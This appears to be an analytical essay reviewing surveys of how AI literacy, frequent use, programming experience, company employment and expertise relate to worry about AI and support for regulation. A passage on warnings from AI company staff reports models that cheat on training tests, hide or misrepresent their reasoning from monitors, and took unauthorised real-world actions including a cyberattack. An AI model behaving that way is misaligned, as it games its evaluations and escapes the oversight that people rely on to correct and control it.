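Study 5 first asked people to work out 12 − 4 and excluded the 20 out of 1,020 who got it wrong. That question catches people who aren't reading at all, but not those who lose interest halfway through a 17-question test. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to judge either a political claim or its opposite. On the survey platform Lucid, the tendency to agree added about 12 percentage points to belief in the claims, compared with about 5 on a higher-quality panel, and attention checks didn't fully solve the problem. Study 4, which has the strongest correlation in the table, recruited its participants through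 Lucid.

The best evidence against the objection is that low scorers gave lower ratings to AI's capability and to the ethics of using it. People who choose high numbers regardless of the question would have rated both highly.

This doesn't rule out people who answer at random. Random answers on a seven-point scale average about 4. If attentive people averaged below 4 on fear and above 4 on capability, random answers would make low scorers look more afraid of AI and less impressed by it, which is the pattern in Study 5. Random answers could also produce the reversal in Study 7 if attentive people leaned towards humans for the first list of tasks and towards AI for the second. But about a fifth of that sample would have had to answer randomly, which is hard to believe of people who passed two attention checks, so the reversal is more secure than the result about fear. The data are public, so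 researchers could check the fear result by dropping everyone who scored close to 4.25 and seeing whether the link remains.

### A reanalysis of Study 3

The link between low scores and use of AI held up in a reanalysis, but in a narrower form. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reexamined the data from Study 3, which averaged how often people used five kinds of AI tool. The overall link held under four statistical methods, but it came mainly from image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. For each of these, 65% to 78% of participants had not used one in the past six months.

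People who scored one standard deviation higher had about a third lower odds of having used one of those four kinds of tool (an odds ratio of 0.68). For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds ratio was 0.94, which is statistically indistinguishable from no link. Inouzhe Valdes did find a link between scores and how often people used writing assistants when using the original paper's control variables, so there may be a real link. But low scorers differ from high scorers mostly in having tried a wider range of less common products.

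Careless answering would also produce this pattern. Someone who picks at random from five options will choose "Never" only a fifth of the time, so they will usually appear to use AI meditation apps more than most respondents do. Their answers about ChatGPT would stand out much less, because the genuine answers to that question were spread across the whole scale. Inouzhe Valdes doesn't test this explanation, but warns that errors in reported use could bias the results if those errors are related to literacy.

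### Other evidence on risk and regulation

Few other studies can confirm or contradict the result on fear, partly because many studies of AI literacy use self-ratings. *A double-edged impact of AI literacy*, for example, has a similar subject (literacy, perceived risk and willingness to use AI products), but it measured literacy by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I can evaluate the pros and cons of using artificial intelligence".

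Other research is mixed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites research in which people with more computer literacy thought algorithms were fairer. It also cites work suggesting that literacy can go with greater perceived risk, because people who know more are more aware of how companies use their personal data. The fears in Study 5 did not include privacy. A test-taker who knows how much data AI systems collect could be more worried about privacy but less afraid that AI will turn against humans. A survey covering only one of these fears would give a misleading picture of their concern.

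Eom and colleagues asked survey participants questions that amount to a short quiz on chatbot errors. 68% of participants rejected the claim that AI never makes things up if it is connected to the internet, and 51% rejected the claim that a well-written prompt will always get the truth. The published tables compare perceived risk by age, gender, party and education, but not by answers to these questions. Researchers could easily use the same data to check whether people who know that chatbots make things up see AI as riskier.

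People who know more about AI may want more regulation of it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI and among those who saw it as a high risk. The difference by knowledge remained in a regression that controlled for perceived risk, age, education, income and political views.

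This does not directly test whether high scorers want more regulation, because surveys can measure AI knowledge without a test. But it can be reconciled with Study 5. If knowledge makes people a little less afraid and also gives them other reasons to want rules, such as knowing how AI systems fail or what data they collect, a better-informed public could be calmer about AI and still want more regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs put less weight than others on safety relative to innovation, although they too preferred safety. People who favor regulation in general may therefore still disagree about how cautious it should be.

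## Frequent and infrequent users of AI

Americans who use AI often are much less anxious about it than those who rarely or never use it, but most frequent users still want more regulation. The main evidence is a national survey from October 2026, reported in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among frequent users, 40% felt more hopeful than anxious about AI and 26% more anxious than hopeful. Among infrequent users and people who had never used it, only 11% felt more hopeful and 58% more anxious. Yet 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all respondents. Even among people who love the technology, 57% did.

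The four-point difference on regulation understates the real gap, because "all respondents" includes the frequent users themselves. The published figures are enough to estimate how everyone else answered. Overall, 40% of respondents were more anxious than hopeful, so if f is the share who use AI frequently,

26f + 58(1 − f) = 40, which gives f ≈ 0.56

The figures for hope give almost the same share (0.55). If 62% of this group and 66% of the whole sample want more regulation, the figure for everyone else must be about

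(66 − 0.56 × 62) / 0.44 ≈ 71%

Frequent users and other people are therefore about 9 points apart on regulation and 32 points apart on anxiety.

Navigator Research interviews about 1,000 registered voters for each of its national surveys (*Navigator Update*, 2026). In its December 2025 survey, it recruited people from an opt-in online panel and counted anyone who used AI daily or weekly as a frequent user. If the October survey used the same methods, both gaps have a margin of error of about 6 points. People who sign up to answer online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than average, so the non-users among them may not be typical.

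Navigator is a progressive project led by pollsters from Global Strategy Group and GBAO, and its advisers include people from the Center for American Progress Action Fund and Planned Parenthood Action Fund. This could affect how it words questions. In December, Navigator reported support for more regulation of AI "to limit its potential negative impact on society", a phrase that gives people a reason to agree. Leading wording would probably raise support among both frequent and infrequent users, so it is less of a problem for comparing the two groups than for estimating how many Americans want regulation.

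### Which worries go with use

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the same difference in mood in a better sample, 1,320 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling, surveyed in June and July 2026. It groups people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Non-users had not used it, light users had used it between once and a few times, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

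| Answer | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Its impact on education and skills will be negative | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Its impact on children's safety online will be negative | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Its impact on jobs will be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Its impact on privacy and data security will be negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |
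| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users were far less gloomy about AI's overall impact, but just as likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy. This seems to be largely because they expected more benefits. In an earlier wave of the survey, in February and March, 72% of heavy users expected AI to be good for medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. Heavy users were not noticeably calmer about their own jobs. Among people who were working, about 42% of heavy users and 46% of non-users worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

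Heavy users did expect the harm to be less severe. Among them, 26% thought the impact on jobs would be very negative, compared with 41% of non-users, and the figures for privacy were 39% and 51%. A survey that only counts how many people expect some harm would not show this difference.

The 8-point gap on regulation is close to the estimate from Navigator's figures. On its own, the gap could be due to chance, since the margin of error is roughly 9 points. Non-users were also more likely than heavy users to say that government had done too much (13% against 6%), while heavy users were more likely to say the amount of regulation was about right.

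The size of the gap in worry depends heavily on the question asked. In a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Navigator asked people to weigh hope against anxiety, so someone who is worried but even more hopeful counts as hopeful in its survey and as worried in the Rutgers one. Many of the frequent users who counted as hopeful in Navigator's survey may therefore also be worried.

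Polls by YouGov (2025) asked for an overall judgement of AI and found a large gap between frequent users and everyone else. In June 2025, 27% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a negative effect on society, and 51% expected a positive one. The results for all respondents imply that about 56% of everyone else expected a negative effect.

Frequent users may also be more likely than other people to trust AI executives' judgement on regulation. A June 2026 survey of more than 1,500 adults, reported in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), asked whose judgement on AI regulation people would trust more. Among all adults, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose the CEO of an AI company, and 40% weren't sure. Among daily users, 34% also chose their member of Congress, but 44% chose the CEO. People who trust a CEO's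 judgement on regulation may still want more regulation.

### Human survival and loss of control

Worry about human extinction has not always followed general anxiety. In an April 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 adult citizens, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users weren't simply more worried about everything.

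Age probably explains part of this. In the same poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, and younger people are more likely to use AI. The timing may also matter, because ChatGPT was less than five months old and its regular users were probably following AI news closely. More than 1,000 technology leaders had just called for a pause in developing large AI systems. Frequent users were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a six-month pause. They were also more likely to oppose one, because fewer of them were unsure.

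A later YouGov poll, from December 2024, found a similar pattern for self-rated knowledge. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all adults. Frequent users tend to think they know more about AI, so the 2023 pattern may have lasted at least until then, though this evidence is indirect.

By autumn 2026, worry about survival was too common to be confined to people who avoid AI, with 73% of adults reporting it in the September Quinnipiac poll. Suppose that 55% of adults are frequent users, as Navigator's figures imply for registered voters. Even if every other adult were concerned, about half of frequent users would have to be concerned as well:

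(73 − 45) / 55 ≈ 51%

That is about twice the share of frequent users who told Navigator that they were more anxious than hopeful. The questions differ, but many frequent users must be hopeful about AI on balance and still worried about human survival. In a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

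### Adjusting for other differences

Frequent users differ from other people in ways that could make them calmer about AI whether or not they used it. In Navigator's October survey, 45% of women and 34% of men were more anxious than hopeful about AI. Gender alone cannot explain much of the 32-point gap between frequent users and other people. Even if every frequent user were a man and everyone else were a woman, it would account for only 11 points. If men made up 60% of frequent users and 40% of the rest, it would account for about 2. Economic confidence is more strongly linked to anxiety about AI, with 49% of economically anxious people and 29% of economically confident people more anxious than hopeful, but it could account for at most 20 points.

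Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, accounted for several such differences at once, using a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their concern about eight possible outcomes, including election deepfakes, AI phone scams, robot carers and conscious robots. The researchers averaged these ratings and adjusted for gender, race, education, income, party, religiosity, trust in science, and views about how cautious or free AI developers should be.

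People who had used a tool such as ChatGPT were 0.26 points less concerned (95% confidence interval about 0.10 to 0.42). The gap between men and women was almost the same, at 0.27 points. The researchers had recorded how often people used such tools, but the regression seems to have compared users with non-users, judging by the label "Used AI Tool" and the size of the coefficients.

AI use was much more strongly linked to approval. Users were 0.86 points more supportive of developing AI further, and 0.65 points more inclined to think its benefits outweigh its risks, both on seven-point scales. This fits the Annenberg results, in which heavy users were far more optimistic about AI overall but expected many of the same harms.

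Support for slowing AI seems to depend more on trust than on use. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a supplement to the AIMS survey, which covers attitudes to AI and its possible sentience. In mid-2023, 1,099 American adults said whether they supported public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development, how often they encountered AI systems, and how often they encountered news or stories about AI. The researchers averaged the last two answers into a single measure of exposure, so that measure only partly reflects use.

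People with more exposure to AI tended to support slowing it less (a standardised coefficient of −0.16), after adjusting for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity and political orientation. When the researchers also adjusted for trust in government, in AI companies and in AI technologies, the coefficient was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their main table gives a coefficient of 0.16 after they added perceived risk as well, but this looks like a copying error, because the entry is identical to the one for trust in government, including the t statistic. A second version of the same regression gives −0.03.

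Among people with the same level of trust in AI and its makers, those with more exposure to AI were no less willing to slow it down. This regression result is consistent with two explanations. Using AI may lead people to trust it and therefore see less need to slow it down. Or people who already trust AI may use it more, in which case exposure might have no effect on their views about slowing it down.

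The correlation between exposure and perceived risk was weak to begin with (−0.11). The correlation between exposure and trust in AI was much stronger (0.49). Perceived risk was an average of four answers, one of which was about human extinction, so the result does not show whether people with more exposure were less worried about extinction.

### Does using AI calm people?

In a March 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), people who had used AI, but not regularly, were only modestly less worried than people who had never used it, which suggests that contact alone does little to calm people. About 60% of those who had never used AI expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, whether or not they had seen someone else use it, compared with 51% of those who had used it but not regularly. Regular users were much less worried, with only 26% expecting negative effects.

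This could mean that it takes a lot of use to reassure someone, or that people who dislike AI try it and then stop. The same poll provides some support for the second explanation. Very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% against 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% against 28%), so about a quarter of the very liberal people who had tried it became regular users, compared with almost half of the very conservative. Liberals were also less likely to expect positive effects from AI. People's politics mostly predate their use of chatbots, so existing attitudes probably influence who keeps using AI, although jobs and other differences between the groups may matter too.

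Gallup found another sign of selection in 2025. Users of smart devices, such as robotic vacuums and fitness trackers, were about 20 points more likely to endorse AI than non-users. Using these devices is unlikely to teach people much about AI's effects on society. More likely, people who like new technology buy more of it and also think better of AI.

Americans haven't become less worried as AI use has risen. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though the question changed slightly. If starting to use AI made a person 32 percentage points less likely to be anxious, which is the gap in Navigator's survey, a 16-point rise in use would lower the share of adults who are anxious by about 5 points. But about half of adults were more concerned than excited in both 2024 and June 2026.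 In polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

Other events may have raised worry enough to hide any calming effect of using AI. But Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI became less positive most among young adults, who are more likely than older people to use it. Anyone who thinks using AI calms people has to explain why this group became more sceptical.

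A stronger test would follow the same people as they start using AI. It would compare

(change in worry among people who started using AI) − (change in worry among people who still don't use it)

This would remove any fixed difference between the groups, such as a lifelong liking for gadgets. The Annenberg survey has suitable data, because 1,241 people answered it in both February–March and June–July 2026. Between the two waves, many people changed how often they said they used AI (a correlation of 0.66) and what impact they expected it to have on the country (a correlation of 0.64). The published report gives average changes in opinion but doesn't compare people who started using AI with people who didn't.

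Even that comparison could mislead, since people may start using AI because they have already become less worried about it. A third wave would help to show which change came first. Researchers could also study people whose jobs require them to use AI, as 31% of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said theirs did. If these people were as calm as those who chose to use it, selection would be a less convincing explanation, although people who dread AI may still avoid such jobs.

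### What people learn from using a chatbot

Frequent use makes people feel informed, but it doesn't seem to teach them much about AI. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48% right, about what people would get by guessing if they had to choose one of two answers. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers report, concludes that use seems to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. Tully and colleagues' finding that low scorers used more kinds of AI tool is further evidence that using AI more doesn't mean knowing more about it.

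Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite an email learns whether it writes well, and perhaps that a clearer request gets a better answer. If they know the subject, they may also notice mistakes. But they can't see from the conversation how the developers chose the training data, adjusted the model's behaviour and tested it for dangerous abilities, or what the company does with the conversation afterwards. This may be why heavy users in the Annenberg survey were much more positive than non-users about education, where they can see what AI does for them, but no less negative about privacy.

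Ordinary use provides even less evidence about where AI may lead. Many helpful answers about recipes and spreadsheets may reassure a user, even though they do little to test the argument that advanced AI may resist being switched off. Nobody in those conversations gives the system a long-term goal and then tries to shut it down.

Using AI could also make someone more worried, even if they learn none of the safety arguments. A translator who sees each new version translate texts that the last one couldn't learns something about how fast AI is improving that a non-user might miss. Whether this excites or frightens them probably depends on what they think will happen to their work.

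## Programmers and AI company staff

In 2018, Americans with a background in computing were more supportive of AI than other Americans. Yet in 2026, some of the most serious warnings about AI came from the people who build it. Both groups have technical training, so something else must explain the difference, such as what they have seen at work or which questions they were answering.

### Computing experience and support for AI

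Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results in 2019 through GovAI, a research group on AI governance. According to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, 58% of people with computer science or programming experience and 56% of those with a computer science or engineering degree supported the development of AI, compared with 41% of all respondents.

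The gap between people with and without this experience was wider than 17 points, since the 41% includes both. How much wider depends on who counted as experienced. The answer choices in GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* included programming experience, which 222 people ticked, and a single college course in computer science, which 501 people ticked. About 36% of the weighted sample reported some kind of computing background. If all of them counted, support among everyone else was

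(41 − 0.36 × 58) / 0.64 ≈ 31%

That would make the gap about 27 points. If only the 222 programmers counted, it would be about 19.

Some of this gap probably comes from who studies computing. Support for developing AI was 57% among people with four-year degrees and 29% among those with no education beyond high school. It was also much higher in rich households than in poor ones, and it was only 35% among women. Zhang and Dafoe put these characteristics into one regression, along with others such as age, race, party and religion. People with computing experience were still significantly more supportive than otherwise similar people without it. A computing degree isn't on their list of significant predictors, perhaps because most people with the degree also have the experience, so the degree adds little once experience is accounted for.

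This support doesn't rule out worry, particularly because participants first read a definition of AI and five examples of its uses, picked at random from a list that included blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer.

Despite the enthusiasm for AI in the same survey, 82% of participants agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management, and only 6% disagreed. The chapter doesn't divide these answers by technical background, but if 36% of participants had computing experience, at most about one in six of them can have disagreed, even if nobody else did. This is weak evidence about views on regulation, because "careful management" could mean anything from a company testing its own products to strict laws.

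Zhang and Dafoe thought the public might be too relaxed about AI. Participants rated harm from AI in the next ten years as less likely and less severe than most of the 15 global risks in the survey, whereas some experts considered unsafe AI a significant danger. They saw this difference as a reason to educate the public, which reverses the deficit model by implying that people who learned more would become more worried.

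### Distrust of AI-written code

Surveys of software developers in 2025 were mostly about whether AI tools work well. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, ran the largest, with more than 49,000 participants, and described the results in *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to Tech.co's *Developers Are Using AI More… But Trusting It Less*, and the share with a favourable view of them fell from 72% to 60%.

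More developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), the main complaints were that AI gave answers that were almost right (66%) and that debugging AI-written code took more time (45%). Among veteran developers, 20% highly distrusted AI output. They may be better at spotting mistakes or may dislike changing how they work. A smaller survey of 1,095 developers by Solidity, a programming language for blockchains, produced similar figures, with 88% using AI at least monthly and 45% distrusting its output.

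None of this shows whether programmers worry more than other people about harm from AI. A programmer who has watched a chatbot fail to fix a simple bug may conclude that AI is too incompetent to threaten anyone, while one who finds its code excellent may worry about what such a capable system could do next. As the tools improve, programmers will probably distrust their output less, but they could become more afraid of losing control of them.

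The fall in trust may also partly reflect who took the survey. Our World in Data points out that the participants aren't a random sample, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Developers who now ask a chatbot their questions have less reason to visit the site. If many of them have stopped visiting, the remaining visitors will be more sceptical of AI than developers in general, even if nobody has changed their mind.

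### Warnings from inside AI companies

Staff at the leading AI companies have voiced concern about AI risk for years. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) described a government-commissioned report on workers who had significant concerns about the safety of their work. Many more were speaking publicly by July 2026, when 1,171 employees signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

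The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that this would allow a slowdown if one ever became necessary. The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown. A signature is therefore evidence of support for regulation, but it doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks a catastrophe is.

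The number of signatures also doesn't show how common this view is. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the day it appeared, when 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. These could be large shares of some companies' staff, but 191 people are a tiny share of Google's. Once their chief executive has signed, staff may also find it easier to sign or harder to refuse. Some signatories don't do technical work, including a recruiter and an account executive.

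In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Two colleagues still at the company publicly agreed with parts of his warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

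These fears were mostly about future systems. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, but eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he didn't think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety at the time. He feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company into taking greater risks.

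By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the strongest internal models their companies already had could be released safely, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Mills's sources described models that cheat on tests during training to earn higher scores, and that hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or write a misleading version of it.

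An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

### What two dozen sources can show

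Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. Their accounts establish that the debates are happening, and may also establish what a model did in a test if several of them saw it. But they can't show what share of employees have these doubts.

If the two companies employed 10,000 people between them and only 5% thought the strongest models were unsafe to release, that would be 500 people, and a reporter could easily find 25 of them. If 60% thought so, the reporter might write much the same article, and "many employees" would be accurate in both cases.

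The people who talk to reporters are also unlikely to be typical. A frightened employee has a stronger reason to contact a journalist than one who thinks the safety work is going well. But worried employees may also keep quiet to protect their careers. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers sound more frightened in private than in the press. Nobody knows which of these two biases is larger.

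An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would avoid much of this. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from May 2026, proposes surveying AI company employees about whether they would join a coordinated work stoppage. That survey would miss people who are worried but wouldn't stop work.

### Money and access to evidence

Company staff may see AI risk differently from outsiders because their income depends on AI. In September, Anthropic was reportedly seeking a stock market valuation of close to $2 trillion, and OpenAI more than $1 trillion. Employees who own shares could lose a lot of money if governments slowed AI development, so they have a reason to play down the danger, even to themselves.

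Axios reports that critics of the companies argue instead that they exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favour established firms. Warning that a product could destroy humanity also implies that it is extremely powerful. But investors and governments want reassurance too. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are sound and governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks. A financial stake could therefore make insiders sound either more or less worried than they are.

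Marketing explains some warnings more plausibly than others. An executive who talks about superintelligence shortly before a share sale may be advertising. It is harder to see what an employee gains by resigning, or by anonymously telling a reporter that the company's best model is unsafe to sell. Money may affect what insiders do more than what they believe. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, even though their developers think it could cause human extinction.

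Insiders also see evidence that outsiders don't. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased system called Model 2, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. An unreleased model isn't necessarily frightening, and Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. But by November, Mills's sources were describing internal models far more powerful than anything the public could use.

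Outsiders can check some of what insiders say. Models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and these incidents are now public. Claims about how the newest models behave in internal tests are much harder to check. Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but said it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models.

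*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the best evidence on why insiders and outsiders disagree. It is based on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and those with little concern about it were largely academics. The researchers had invited 182 people, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

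Participants offered several explanations for the divide. One former company researcher thought that people inside the companies had learned from "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", having watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. More sceptical participants replied that the companies answer to investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate. Some academics described pressure in their own field, where the culture rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised the idea of explosive AI progress risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

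Academic scepticism may have weakened since those interviews. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

People who already worry about AI may be more likely to join AI companies, which complicates the case for trusting insiders. Some of the company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join AI companies, so these people may have been worried before they saw anything secret. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may worry more because they probably see more of the evidence. But they may also have joined earlier, when fewer people without strong beliefs about AI would have wanted the job.

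Selection is probably not the whole explanation, because new models have surprised even people who expected rapid progress. A Google engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the recent pace of progress was a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. But being surprised by what a model can do is different from discovering that nobody can control it. A company could separate the effects of access and selection by anonymously polling the same employees before and after they start working with a new model.

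## AI experts and the American public asked the same questions

The paired surveys that McClain and colleagues ran in 2024 are better evidence of how worried AI experts are in general than warnings from AI company staff, which show only that some insiders are frightened. The experts were much less worried than the public about AI overall, but just as worried about some specific harms.

### How the experts were chosen

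The 5,410 members of the public belonged to a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. The researchers could weight the public's answers to match the adult population because official statistics show how many Americans there are of each age, gender and level of education. There is no list of AI experts to sample from, and no reliable count of how many are women or work at universities.

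The researchers therefore used their own list of conference authors and presenters. The conferences included NeurIPS, a major machine learning research meeting, as well as trade shows and meetings on fairness, government and finance. The researchers identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. By the end of October 2024, 1,013 had completed the survey, a response rate of 12%.

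According to the detailed tables from Pew Research Center (2025), 66% of these experts worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. Students made up 40%, and 68% had spent less than ten years working on or studying AI. Many of the experts were therefore early in their careers.

The researchers had no population figures to weight the expert answers by, so they left them unweighted and warned that the answers represent only the people who responded. The published margin of error, 3.1 percentage points, doesn't account for any differences between those people and the 88% who didn't take part.

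This is unlikely to explain why only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. For all the experts on the list to match the public, the share among those who didn't respond would have to be

(51 − 0.12 × 15) / 0.88 ≈ 56%

It is hard to believe that people who ignored the survey were almost four times as likely to be concerned as those who answered it. But a difference of a few points between experts and the public could easily have disappeared or reversed if more experts had responded.

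### General worry and specific harms

The size of the gap varies widely between questions. "Highly concerned" here means extremely or very concerned.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit me | 15% | 43% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 20% | 35% |
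| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about AI being used to impersonate people | 65% | 78% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| More concerned that government won't go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |

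Experts were much less worried than the public overall, but equally worried about bias and inaccurate information. This is possible because people answering the first question had to weigh their concern against their excitement, and experts expected far more good to come from AI. Among experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 76% expected to benefit personally, compared with 24%.

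Other research suggests that many AI scientists expect large benefits but also take the harms seriously. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises Bao and others’ survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

Experts were less worried than the public about jobs overall, but most still expected AI to reduce jobs in some occupations. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and the two groups also gave similar answers about journalists and software engineers. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. But only 39% of experts expected fewer jobs in the economy as a whole, compared with 64% of the public, and 19% expected more, compared with 5%. Many experts seem to expect other jobs to replace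 the ones AI takes over. Whether that will happen is at least as much a question about economics as about AI.

Unsure respondents complicate some of the other comparisons. Among people who gave an opinion, almost the same share of experts (67%) and the public (65%) expected AI to have a negative effect on elections. The shares of all respondents were further apart (61% and 50%), mainly because 23% of the public weren't sure, compared with 9% of experts.

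### Differences other than expertise

Some disagreements about AI among experts follow gender. Among the experts, 24% of women and 11% of men were more concerned than excited. The gap in optimism was larger, with 36% of women and 63% of men expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that female experts were also much more worried than male experts about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information, though not about job loss. All of these experts worked on AI, so their disagreement can't be explained simply by who knows about AI and who doesn't.

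The gender gap is smaller than the gap between experts and the public. Among female experts, 24% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 46% of men in the general public.

Experts at universities and private companies differed most on trust. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts and 59% of the public. Inside knowledge, financial interests and selection could all contribute to the difference between the two groups of experts, as with the warnings from company staff. The two groups were much closer on general worry, with 15% of university experts and 12% of company experts more concerned than excited.

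The experts also differed from the public in age and ethnicity. Half of them were Asian, and 79% were under 45. In the public survey, Asian and younger adults were less worried than average. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how worried the public would be if it had the same ethnic mix as the experts. The four ethnic groups that Pew reports (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) made up 32%, 2%, 5% and 50% of the experts. Among the public, 54%, 47%, 47% and 28% of these groups were more concerned than excited, so the estimate is

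(32 × 54 + 2 × 47 + 5 × 47 + 50 × 28) / 89 ≈ 39%

Matching the experts' ages instead lowers the public's 51% to about 45%, and matching their mix of men and women lowers it to 48%. If these reductions of 6 and 3 points simply add to the earlier 12-point reduction, a public with the experts' demographic make-up would be at about 30%, still twice the experts' 15%.

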